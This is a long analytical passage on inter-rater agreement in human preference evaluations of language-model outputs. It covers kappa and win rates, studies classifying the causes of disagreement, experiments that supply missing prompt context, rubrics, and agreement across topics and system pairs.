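Underspecified prompts do not produce a distinctive pattern of votes. Suppose that for the coffee question, output A is better for a healthy person and output B is better for someone with high blood pressure. If 74.5% of raters imagine a healthy person asking and the rest imagine someone with high blood pressure, the votes split 74.5 to 25.5 in favor of A.

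Self-agreement then depends on whether raters imagine the same person each time. Those who do will repeat their verdicts, as raters with firm tastes would. If every rater instead imagines someone new each time, some verdicts will change and self-agreement will be 62%, the same as for raters who can see no difference on most items. Both cases are plausible. Jenke and King describe some accounts that treat survey answers as lasting dispositions, and others in which people form a judgment when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

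Comparing raters across many prompts might distinguish even habitual readings from taste. A rater who likes short answers probably likes them on most topics, so the same people repeatedly side together. There is less reason to expect that people who imagine a healthy coffee drinker will also share an assumption about who is asking for help with a spreadsheet. If shared assumptions don't carry over between prompts, every pair of raters would agree about 62% of the time, even though each rater's self-agreement was 100%.

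If raters interpret a request anew each time they compare the outputs, the data look the same as when the outputs are close in quality. Supplying the facts missing from the request can distinguish the two explanations, because it should not increase agreement if the outputs were equally good for everyone.

### Agreement and the win rate

None of these figures establishes whether one system is better. Suppose 55% of raters would choose A on every item. Raw agreement is 50.5%, and since $p$ never varies, kappa is exactly zero. But in 1,000 independent judgments, A can expect 550 wins, which is 50 more than an even split. The standard deviation under an even split is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.25} = 15.8$, so $z$ is about 3.2, and equally good systems would produce a lead that large in either direction less than 0.2% of the time. (One verdict on each of 1,000 items would satisfy the independence condition;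 several verdicts per item need a different standard error.)

At the other extreme, A could win half the items unanimously and lose the other half unanimously. Agreement would be perfect, and A's win rate would be 50%.

| Raters' split | Win rate of A | Raw agreement | Kappa by system | Kappa by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 on every item | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55–45 for A on every item | 55% | 50.5% | 0 | 0.01 |
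| 90–10 for A on every item | 90% | 82% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 90–10, for A on half the items and B on half | 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Unanimous, for A on half the items and B on half | 50% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Two systems can therefore be near-equivalent without producing close outputs, meaning outputs between which individual raters have no firm preference. But if the outputs are close on every item, the systems must be near-equivalent. Of these two properties, only closeness explains why raters disagree. However, an even split on one item does not prove that its outputs are close, because half the raters may strongly prefer one output and half the other.

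Kappa can be low even when raters are very accurate, if one verdict is much more common than the other. Kraemer gives the example of a disease that 5% of patients have and a diagnosis that is right 95% of the time, both for patients with the disease and for those without it. Kappa is 0.45, which common guidelines would class as mediocre. Similarly, suppose system A's output is better than B's on 95% of items, and raters pick the better output 95% of the time, whichever system produced it. Any two raters would agree on about 90% of items and A would get about 90% of the votes, but kappa would still be 0.45.

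Raw agreement limits how high the win rate can be. Since a variance can't be negative, $W$ is at most $\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{(P_o - \frac{1}{2})/2}$. If agreement is 52%, neither system can have a true win rate above 60%. At 62% agreement, the limit is 74.5%.

Random errors lower agreement and shrink the preferred system's lead, but they do not reverse it. If careful raters choose A 60% of the time and 51% of the pool is guessing, A wins 54.9% of all votes. Clayton and colleagues show that when the error rate $t$ is known, you can recover the original share by subtracting $t$ from the observed share and dividing by $1 - 2t$. Guessers are wrong half the time, so $t$ is 0.255 here, and the correction gives 60%. It works only if errors are unrelated to what people prefer, and would fail if, for example, only the people who preferred A were careless.

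### Independence and ties

The formulas assume that raters judge any given item independently. Raters agree more often on easy items than on hard ones, and $p$ already allows for that. Assuming independence across a whole class of items is a stronger assumption, and a mistaken one when the items differ. Uebersax gives the example of patients who each have a 70% chance of a positive diagnosis, so that two doctors both make it 49% of the time. If half the patients have a 50% chance and half a 90% chance, the average is still 70%, but both doctors make the diagnosis 53% of the time. Independence on a given item fails when raters discuss items, see earlier votes, or share a habit such as favoring the left-hand output.

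Self-agreement is also valid as a measure only if raters have forgotten their first verdict and nothing relevant has changed between the two ratings. A rater who guesses, then remembers and repeats the guess, will appear to have a firm preference.

When raters may call a tie, each item has three shares, and expected raw agreement is the sum of their squares. Its minimum is one third, compared with one half when ties aren't allowed. Kraemer's version of kappa for several categories divides the sum of the three shares' variances across items by the sum of each category's $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is its overall share. Kappa can be well above zero even if raters have no common preference on any item. Suppose raters call a tie 80% of the time on half the items and 20% of the time on the other half, and otherwise split evenly between A and B. Kappa is 0.22, entirely because raters share a sense of which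 pairs are close.

How readily a rater calls ties also affects self-agreement. A rater who calls ties readily will tend to do so again when shown the same item a second time, and will keep disagreeing with raters who rarely call them. This widens the gap between self-agreement and raw agreement, just as differences in taste would.

Forcing a choice avoids these problems but hides how many raters were indifferent. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices are compatible with any share of ties short of 100%. A 75–25 split could mean that three-quarters of raters prefer A and one-quarter prefer B, or that half prefer A and the other half see no difference and choose at random. The first study above has nearly the same split, so its "careless" 51% could be conscientious raters who had no preference and no way to say so.

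## Reading the disputed items: classifications of disagreement

Vote counts do not show why raters split, so some researchers read the disputed items and try to work out the reasons. Zhang and colleagues did this for two public preference datasets and concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes and unclear requests, and few from rater error. Their list of reasons is useful, but their conclusion is much less secure because of how they chose and coded the items.

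### Ten categories

In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of outputs. Two were crowd workers and two were experts (*Whose Gold?*). They picked the better output or called a tie, and rated the winner as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, but its raters scored each output separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also restored roughly 2,000 pairs that the public release had left out because raters disagreed too much. Both collections date from 2024, so neither includes current systems.

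An item counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which output was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters significantly preferred opposite outputs on 11% of items in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging items from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2, and drew up ten categories of causes, allowing several per item. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new items from each collection. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when they had to choose exactly the same set of causes. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62.

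| Class | What the outputs differ in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | reading of an underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | what the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
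| Refusals | two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | invented facts, broken text and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162%, so a typical item has one or two causes. Style accounts for half of the labels in MultiPref and two-thirds in HelpSteer2, and verbosity alone is about twice as common as underspecification. The percentages are rough, since a figure of 20% from 100 items has a margin of error of about eight points. They also depend on the prompts. MultiPref takes some from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers, which helps explain why refusals are a much more common cause there.

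One underspecified prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one output, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. The other output shows a command prompt for the user to type into. Which is better depends on whether the user wanted a character or a simulation.

The example for verbosity is the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One output discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Raters may well have disagreed about length. But the prompt also doesn't say who the gift is for, so the item could equally be an example of underspecification.

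In one example of an error, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one output recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. Zhang and colleagues explain that errors can be hard to notice, or that raters may differ on how much an error matters. If a rater preferred this output because they missed the error, the disagreement came from that rater's mistake, so some of the 14% and 24% in this category is probably rater error.

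### What the selection leaves out

Zhang and colleagues' definition of a diverging item excludes most of the disagreement that near-equivalent outputs would cause. If two outputs are about equally good, raters will tend to call ties or report slight preferences in both directions, and Zhang and colleagues remove items with only such verdicts. They also class an item as high agreement when nobody rejects the majority's choice, so three votes for A and one tie appear to count as agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, most disagreements were between one rater who called a tie and another who chose a side. When both raters chose a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

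Setting slight preferences aside makes sense because they are less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same output 68% of the time, and their "slightly better" verdicts were so much less consistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones. But excluding slight preferences means that the ten categories describe strong disagreements, so their frequencies can't show how often raters disagree because the outputs are close.

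The filter does much less to exclude careless raters. Suppose three raters significantly prefer A and the fourth picks one of MultiPref's five options at random. Two of the five favor B, so the item has a 40% chance of counting as diverging. If one rater in ten guessed like this on every item, about 15% of items with an obvious winner would count as diverging. That would be a substantial part of the 39%.

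None of the ten categories covers careless raters, so coders had to explain disagreements caused by carelessness in some other way. Other classifications do include carelessness. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between raters, describes one by Sandri and colleagues (2023) for offensive language, which lists sloppy work alongside ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. The survey's own scheme divides causes into the data, the task and the raters, and separately marks which kinds of variation are systematic and which are random. The second distinction is needed here because a disagreement attributed to the rater could come from either a lasting taste or a slip.

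Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the disagreement isn't pure noise. They trained models to predict from the text alone which items would divide raters. Given one strongly diverging item and one other item, their best models ranked the diverging one as more divisive 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 64.8% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% by chance. If all disagreement came from raters guessing regardless of the outputs, the text would not help predict it. The models' modest success rules out only the extreme view that carelessness explains all the disagreement.

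### Comparing disputed items with agreed ones

A coder who knows that raters disagreed can usually find a sensible reason for it. Two outputs nearly always differ in length or layout, and a careless vote for the longer one looks the same as a considered preference for detail. Agreement among the coders shows that they find the same explanation plausible, but not that the raters voted for that reason.

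Testing whether a feature such as verbosity explains disagreement requires coding agreed items too, because verbosity would explain little if it stood out just as often when raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues coded only disputed items. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later collection, raters wrote reasons for their preferences, and 31.2% mentioned length or detail, according to a keyword search. This figure covers all items, whether or not raters agreed, and stated reasons are not the same as coders' labels. Still, it suggests that length is a common consideration in general, not just on disputed items.

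*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) includes both agreed and disputed cases. HealthBench is a medical test in which physicians give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an AI system's response meets a given criterion, rather than comparing two responses. In a separate process, physicians had tagged prompts that lacked context or had ambiguous wording, as well as prompts on which medical knowledge itself is uncertain.

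| Prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

A coder who reads only the disputed cases could blame unclear prompts for too much of the disagreement. In these figures, prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording account for about 59% of the disputed cases, but also for 36% of the agreed ones. If disagreement on these prompts fell to the 13.2% seen on prompts with neither problem, the total number of disputed cases would fall by about 31%. This estimate assumes that unclear prompts are otherwise similar to clear ones. Experiments avoid that assumption by adding context to the same prompt.

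Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. This can be consistent with the 31% figure, which estimates the share of disputes that would disappear if the prompts were clear. The 3% reflects how poorly a tag predicts whether physicians will disagree on a particular case. Even when the prompt is unclear, they agree on 72% of cases.

Differences in physicians' strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and most of the variation remains unexplained. The unexplained part could be physicians' lasting views on particular cases or chance variation in their judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice.

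### Asking the raters themselves

Raters know their reasons better than a coder does, particularly if they record them at the time. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used raters' own explanations to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Four people read 500 pairs of statements, said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, each reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them.

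In one case, the first statement was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One person chose "implied", explaining "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", apparently having misread cents as dollars, but rejected that label on review. Two others had said that the first statement gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted their reasoning.

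The raters rejected 11% of their own explanations, and 37.6% of items had at least one label that the rater who gave it no longer supported. Removing the rejected labels raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Much of the disagreement remained, as the other labels still averaged 1.5 different answers per item.

Both mistakes and legitimate differences were therefore common, although the researchers had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed. Some people may also have changed their minds because they read good arguments for another label, so their original label was not necessarily a mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a statistical model to the same data and found that item difficulty, lasting differences between raters and momentary lapses all affected the labels.

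The raters in these studies were not comparing generated outputs, and mistakes may be less frequent when raters are only asked which answer they prefer. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) found that apparent disagreements in *ToxiREX*, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, often reflected defensible interpretations. Still, a coder who looked only at the newspaper item might well have invented a defensible interpretation to explain the misreading.

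*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how raters moved through the prompt and the two outputs in pairwise comparisons. Raters reread a section in 54% of trials. Rereading was associated with agreement, while longer paths that looped back and forth were associated with disagreement. The researchers suggest flagging unusually fast reading as a possible sign of poor work and repeated rereading as a possible sign of low confidence. Reading behavior can reveal verdicts from people who barely looked at the outputs, but it can't show what a rater values.

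### Can better instructions remove disagreement?

Amidei and colleagues based their 2018 argument that some disagreement is inherent on an attempt to write instructions for rating computer-generated questions about a passage of text. They revised the criteria over three pilots with four raters, then ran a final round with seven. Agreement on every criterion stayed below 0.67, and the lowest value was 0.11. After discussing the disputed ratings, they sorted the causes into five groups:

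- Style and taste: some British raters found "in what city" awkward and wanted "which".
- Background knowledge: only people who knew the television series *Doctor Who* could make sense of a scrambled question about Time Lords.
- Personal assumptions: raters disagreed about whether "the Panthers" in the passage were the Carolina Panthers in the question.
- Common-sense inferences: the passage said that a Bible was printed in Paris, and one rater refused to infer that it was published there.
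- Attention to detail: some raters did not notice that a question had changed the Palace of the Four Winds into the "Palace of Four Windows".

Only the first of these is clearly a matter of taste. A second look could correct the mistake of missing the word "Windows", and researchers can recruit people with the relevant knowledge. A rule could settle whether printing counts as publishing. Piwek had taken part in an earlier study in which three raters discussed the criteria over three rounds, and their agreement reached 0.94 on one criterion. Amidei and colleagues reply that such discussion takes too much time for crowd work and that another group might agree on different standards.

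Amidei and colleagues object to such rules mainly because the rules can change what the ratings measure. People use language in many ways, and if raters must all apply one narrow standard, developers will build systems that meet it but sound less natural. Amidei and colleagues also propose an upper limit on agreement, above which researchers should suspect that the task was too constrained.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a cautionary story about researchers studying television violence, who wrote such strict definitions that their raters agreed closely. But the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

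Lucia Specia, a computer scientist, made a related case in her talk "Disagreement in Human Evaluation: Blame the Task not the Annotators". Her abstract, in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Human Evaluation of NLP Systems (HumEval)* (2021), is more moderate than the title. It lists poor training, low pay, missing expertise and cheating among the causes that lie with raters, and a vague definition, poor guidelines, a bad setup and inherent subjectivity among those that lie with the task. Specia accepts that a good experiment would control many of these but argues that subjectivity is much harder to deal with. Someone can therefore blame the task and still think better instructions would help.

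Amidei and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their raters were distracted or misunderstood the guidelines. Kraus and Kroll call disagreement from such causes noise, and recommend practice rounds, short sessions and small pilots to find out where the instructions confuse people. But they advise against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively.

Whether a rule helps depends on what the comparison is for. If the aim is to find out which system people prefer, telling raters to choose the shorter answer would increase agreement by replacing their preferences with the researcher's. The researcher could still make sure that raters read both answers, since that would not replace their preferences. In a factual check, however, the researcher does want everyone to apply the same standard.

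### Verdicts without a preference

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that raters already hold the preferences they report, which underlies the conclusion that disagreement reflects taste. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's verdicts. Drawing on survey research, they argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one only when asked. Both can happen even when people pay attention.

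Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Forty-four of these were exact repeats. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as showing no real preference, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as problems with the measurement and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

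The repeated scores are good evidence that some ratings are unstable, but the classification has the same weakness as other explanations supplied afterward. It depends largely on the content being rated. An inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as no preference, while an inconsistent rating of a reply about a controversial celebrity counts as a preference formed on the spot. Either could also come from a rater who wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but a person can pass a check and lose focus later.

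Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, because raters may interpret the same instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeated items cannot reveal this problem, just as they cannot reveal habitual readings of a vague prompt. If the researcher meant only one of these things, the instructions need fixing.

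## Experiments that supply missing context

Malaviya and colleagues tested whether vague prompts cause disagreement by giving crowd workers and automatic judges the missing context. Human agreement rose by only a few points, and the raters who saw the context also filled in a checklist, which could itself have raised agreement.

### Vague prompts in public benchmarks

Malaviya and colleagues started with 3,580 prompts from five collections that researchers use to test language models. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more categories.

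| Category | Example | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 2% |

A prompt can be open-ended without being vague. A request to summarize mRNA research, for example, has many possible good answers, but a rater can often tell which of two is better. An incomplete or ambiguous prompt makes the rater guess what the person wanted, and at most about a fifth of the prompts were like this.

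The experiment used only the 1,881 prompts (53% of the total) that three language models all classified as needing more context. Adding context across a whole benchmark would therefore probably have a smaller average effect.

### Context as questions and answers

The context consisted of follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one pair might be "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." For someone making their first pumpkin pie, the questions covered diet, the number of servings and the time available. Language models wrote about nine questions per prompt, and GPT-4o chose a consistent set of answers. Crowd workers who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important, so some of the context was probably irrelevant.

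In the first condition, neither the systems nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it, so any change in agreement had to come from how they judged the outputs. In the third, the systems also received the context before generating their outputs.

Malaviya and colleagues chose three pairs of systems that were adjacent in the Chatbot Arena rankings at the time. For each pair and condition, three raters judged each of 100 items, giving 2,700 verdicts in all. The table gives human agreement, measured as the average share of raters who gave an item's most common verdict.

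| Systems | No context | Context for raters | Context for raters and systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Only one of the six gains was statistically significant, the 8.7-point gain for Claude and Llama when both raters and systems had the context. But with only 100 items, the standard error of each gain is about three points, so a gain of less than about six points could not reach significance.

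All six gains were positive, which is more convincing than any one of them alone. The average gain was 4.1 points when only raters had the context and 5.7 points when systems had it too. If the three pairs are treated as independent, each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

### How much disagreement the context removed

The published percentages are precise enough to recover how the votes split. The win rates leave out items with no majority, and GPT-4o's 40.24% without context fits 33 wins in 82 items, so the other 18 of the 100 items must have been three-way splits. Combining this with the majority share gives the number of unanimous items. These are the totals for the three pairs of systems:

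| | No context | Context for raters | Context for raters and systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 77 | 93 | 107 |
| Two against one | 170 | 175 | 161 |
| Three-way split | 53 | 32 | 32 |
| Raw agreement | 44.6% | 50.4% | 53.6% |

Giving the raters context therefore removed about a tenth of the disagreement between pairs of raters, and giving it to both removed about a sixth. These figures are well below the 31% that the HealthBench tags suggested for unclear medical prompts, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

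To compare the majority shares with chance, we need to know how often individual raters called a tie. Among items with a majority, most raters called a tie on 4% to 11% when there was no context, and on 14% to 20% when both raters and systems had it. Individual tie votes must have been more common than the lowest of these figures, because every three-way split includes one. If half the lone dissenters in two-to-one splits called a tie, ties made up 17% to 22% of the votes in every cell.

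The chance level of the majority share is then about 65%. Without context, raters comparing the Claude and Llama outputs agreed no more than expected by chance, and agreement on the other two pairs was about six points above chance. With context, agreement was seven to ten points above chance. This corresponds to a rise in kappa from roughly 0.1 to 0.25. Other assumptions about ties would shift these values somewhat, but agreement would still be low in every condition.

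So missing facts explain some of the disagreement, but two raters with the same facts still gave different verdicts 46% of the time. The context may have left out something important. Many of the outputs may also have been close in quality, since the two systems in each pair had similar rankings.

### The checklist

Before giving an overall verdict, raters in both context conditions had to say whether each output satisfied each follow-up answer. With nine questions and two outputs, this meant about 18 checks. Raters without context gave only the overall verdict.

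A checklist like this could raise agreement by itself, because it makes people read both outputs closely and gives everyone the same criteria. Malaviya and colleagues also found that raters with context were less likely to mention style, tone or length when explaining their choices, but a checklist about content would have that effect too. A better design would give some raters the context without the checklist, and others a checklist of general questions without the context.

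The results for automatic judges have a similar problem. Their agreement rose by 3 to 11 points with context, and every gain was significant, but the prompt with context also told them to choose the output that met more of the constraints.

Part of their gain may also come from fewer ties. The winning verdict was a tie on 6% to 8% of the items without context and on less than 1% with it. When five judges guess between two options, the most popular option gets 69% of the votes on average, but this falls to 62% if each judge calls a tie one time in ten. Fewer ties would therefore have raised the judges' agreement score even if their preferences were no more alike than before.

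The paper also appears to use the wrong baseline for another result. On items where one output satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other, human agreement was between 77% and 83%. The paper compares this with a human baseline of 68.0%, 64.0% and 73.2% for the three pairs, but these are the automatic judges' figures. With the correct baseline, the gains are 11 to 13 points instead of 9 to 15. The corrected comparison is still unfair, because the baseline includes every item, while the context figures include only items on which the outputs clearly differed. A fair comparison would use the same items judged without context.

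### Reversed rankings

Context also changed which system won. Without it, human raters preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash on 49% of items and GPT-4o on 40%. When the systems and the raters both had the context, raters preferred GPT-4o on 53% of items and Gemini-1.5-Flash on 33%. The ranking of Gemma and Jamba also reversed.

Malaviya and colleagues take such reversals as a reason to doubt evaluations without context. But when only the raters had the context, the human majority kept the same winner in all three pairs. The human majority reversed only after the systems wrote new outputs. GPT-4o may be better than Gemini at using details about the person asking, which is a different ability from answering a question without them.

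The human counts are also small. GPT-4o originally trailed 33 items to 40, and two equal systems would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. It later led 48 to 30, and equal systems would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. The automatic judges provide firmer evidence of a reversal because they compared outputs for all 1,881 prompts. When the evaluators had the context and the systems did not, the automatic judges changed their preferred system in all three pairs, but the human raters did not.

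### Judging for a stated user

If people disagree because they imagine different users, changing the user should change the verdict on the same two outputs. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) tests this with automatic judges, which compared answers to programming problems from the point of view of four users with different levels of experience. When the judges compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, one model won 3% of comparisons for the beginner, 1% for the intermediate user and 8% for the researcher, but 91% for the advanced user.

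If one rater pictured a beginner and another an advanced programmer, they would therefore disagree on most of these items, even if both were careful and had no personal preferences. This shows that leaving the user unstated can cause a great deal of disagreement, at least among automatic judges. It does not establish how often people picture such different users.

Itzhak and colleagues also rewrote the problems to suit each user and had the models answer again. The same model then won 77% of comparisons for the beginner, 55% for the intermediate user, 43% for the researcher and 58% for the advanced user. The gap between the highest and lowest win rates fell from 90 points to 34, perhaps because each user now had answers written for them. Rewrites that ignored the user barely changed the original results, so rewording alone does not explain the shift.

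### Rewording the question and dropping hard prompts

Raters also have to work out what the researcher is asking them to judge. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, an early study of chatbot replies, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) asked crowd workers how specific each reply was to its context. Kappa was 0.12. The researchers suspected that the question was hard to understand, so in a new survey they asked how common the reply was and gave more intuitive examples. Kappa rose to 0.31.

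Lowe and colleagues conclude that wording has a large effect on agreement. That is plausible, but the new question also changed what raters were judging. A reply can be uncommon without being specific to the conversation, so raters may have agreed more because the new judgment was easier. They also scored single replies rather than comparing two.

Researchers can also drop the prompts that raters find hard to judge. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for image generators in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*. Their difficult prompts included "a futuristic sculpture", which is subjective, and a request for a bottle of Irn-Bru, which a rater can't check without knowing the Scottish soft drink. They used the scores raters gave to single images to identify the prompts on which raters agreed fairly well, then looked at side-by-side comparisons for those prompts.

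In one set of about 1,000 prompts, they kept 531, and the average alpha for side-by-side comparisons rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. In another, they kept 725, and alpha rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Hard prompts therefore seem to be a minor cause of disagreement in these comparisons, although the screening may have missed prompts that are hard only when raters compare two images.

### More than one reasonable answer

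Even a single rater may find more than one verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a task indeterminate when this happens or when raters have principled disagreements. A rater deciding whether a comment is toxic might find both yes and no defensible, depending on the cultural context. If the form allows only one answer, the researcher never learns that the rater also found the other acceptable.

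Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a "response set", meaning every answer they consider reasonable. Two raters who each mark both yes and no agree completely, but a forced choice could record them as disagreeing. Their model treats this effect of forced choice as a third source of variation, alongside different interpretations and lapses of attention.

The distinction matters when researchers choose an automatic judge by its agreement with people, because models differ in how they resolve doubtful cases. When a model gave the negative answer about a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the model. A judge that shares people's views could therefore score badly if it chooses differently when both answers seem acceptable. According to the later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems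 under Rating Indeterminacy*, selecting judges by forced choices gave results up to 31% worse than selecting them by response sets.

That figure depends on assumptions about how often raters would have accepted another answer. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for this rate. Their experiments show what could go wrong, but they don't measure how often people see two reasonable verdicts.

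For pairwise comparison, they recommend a clearly defined tie option. Lv and colleagues omitted one because ties were noisy in their pilots. When the prompt is vague, a tie would also hide why a rater is uncertain. A rater who thinks "A for a beginner, B for an expert" does not consider the outputs equal. An "it depends" option, with space to say on what, would record the reason.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an output. Good rubrics can lead raters to the same verdict. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters compared 100 pairs of outputs. They chose the output that the paper labels as better 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by a Gemini model. If the two raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, they would have agreed on about 85% of items with the human rubrics and 52% with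 the generated ones.

The experiment had no condition without a rubric, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. *JudgmentBench* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using outputs of known relative quality. Human raters preferred the better output in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons, but when they scored outputs against a rubric, the equivalent figure was only 54.2%. Detailed criteria can apparently make people miss differences they notice when comparing whole outputs.

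Rubrics can also increase agreement without making verdicts more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) compared automatic judges given the original rubric, a clarified rubric, or a version with random clauses added. The last version controlled for the extra text, which Malaviya and colleagues did not do. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, clarification raised alpha among the judges by at least 0.05 over both other versions. But the judges' agreement with the human experts changed by only −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On two other collections, the gain in alpha was too small to meet the criterion set in advance.

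The judges had apparently converged on an interpretation that was no closer to the experts' own. Human raters might do the same with a checklist, so some of the gain in the context experiment could come from raters adopting the researchers' criteria, even when these differ from what the person asking would want.

The right criteria also seem to vary by question. When Lv and colleagues had an automatic judge score research reports with a general rubric written by people, its choice matched the human majority on 48.8% of pairs, about chance level. With rubrics that a trained model wrote for each question, the match rate was 65.7% at best.

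### Agreement by topic

In the same dataset, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa was much higher on some topics than on others, even though all the raters had the same instructions. They used the guidelines described earlier, and if their criteria conflicted, they were to put relevance to the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence.

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Implied raw agreement |
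|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to subjectivity, since raters can check more of the claims in a legal report than in one about art. This may be right, but the topics could differ in other ways. The best answer to a question about daily life may depend more on who is asking, as in the coffee example. The two reports may also have been closer in quality on some topics, because researchers kept only the best two candidates for each question.

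Adding context to the arts and law questions would help show why raters agree less on the arts questions. The gap between the topics should shrink if arts questions have low agreement because they omit more information, but most of the gap should remain if people have different tastes in writing about art.

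## Comparing agreement on close and distant systems

If raters disagree because the systems are nearly equivalent, they should agree more when one system is clearly stronger. Lee and colleagues found higher agreement in such cases in their chatbot votes, although most of the increase was in the agreement expected by chance.

Raw agreement is bound to rise somewhat as one system's overall lead grows, but a moderate lead has little effect. With forced choices, a win rate of 70% guarantees agreement of only 58%, so a study needs very unequal systems or a great many items to detect this rise.

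### Research reports from six systems

Hwang and colleagues make the most direct comparison. For each of 200 computer science questions, experts read reports from three of six systems and ranked them gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed. The five experts took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Each ranking implies three pairwise verdicts, so the 200 questions give 600 pairs of reports. Two experts judged every pair.

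| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Expert and automatic judge agree |
|---|---|---|
| Best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Best, third and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |

Experts agreed 18 percentage points more often when comparing the best and worst systems than when comparing the best two. But six systems form 15 pairs, so the 600 comparisons included only about 40 per pair. The standard errors are therefore about eight points for the best two and seven for the best and worst. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 38 points, and chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. To detect a true difference of 18 points four times out of five, the study would have needed about 110 comparisons per pair.

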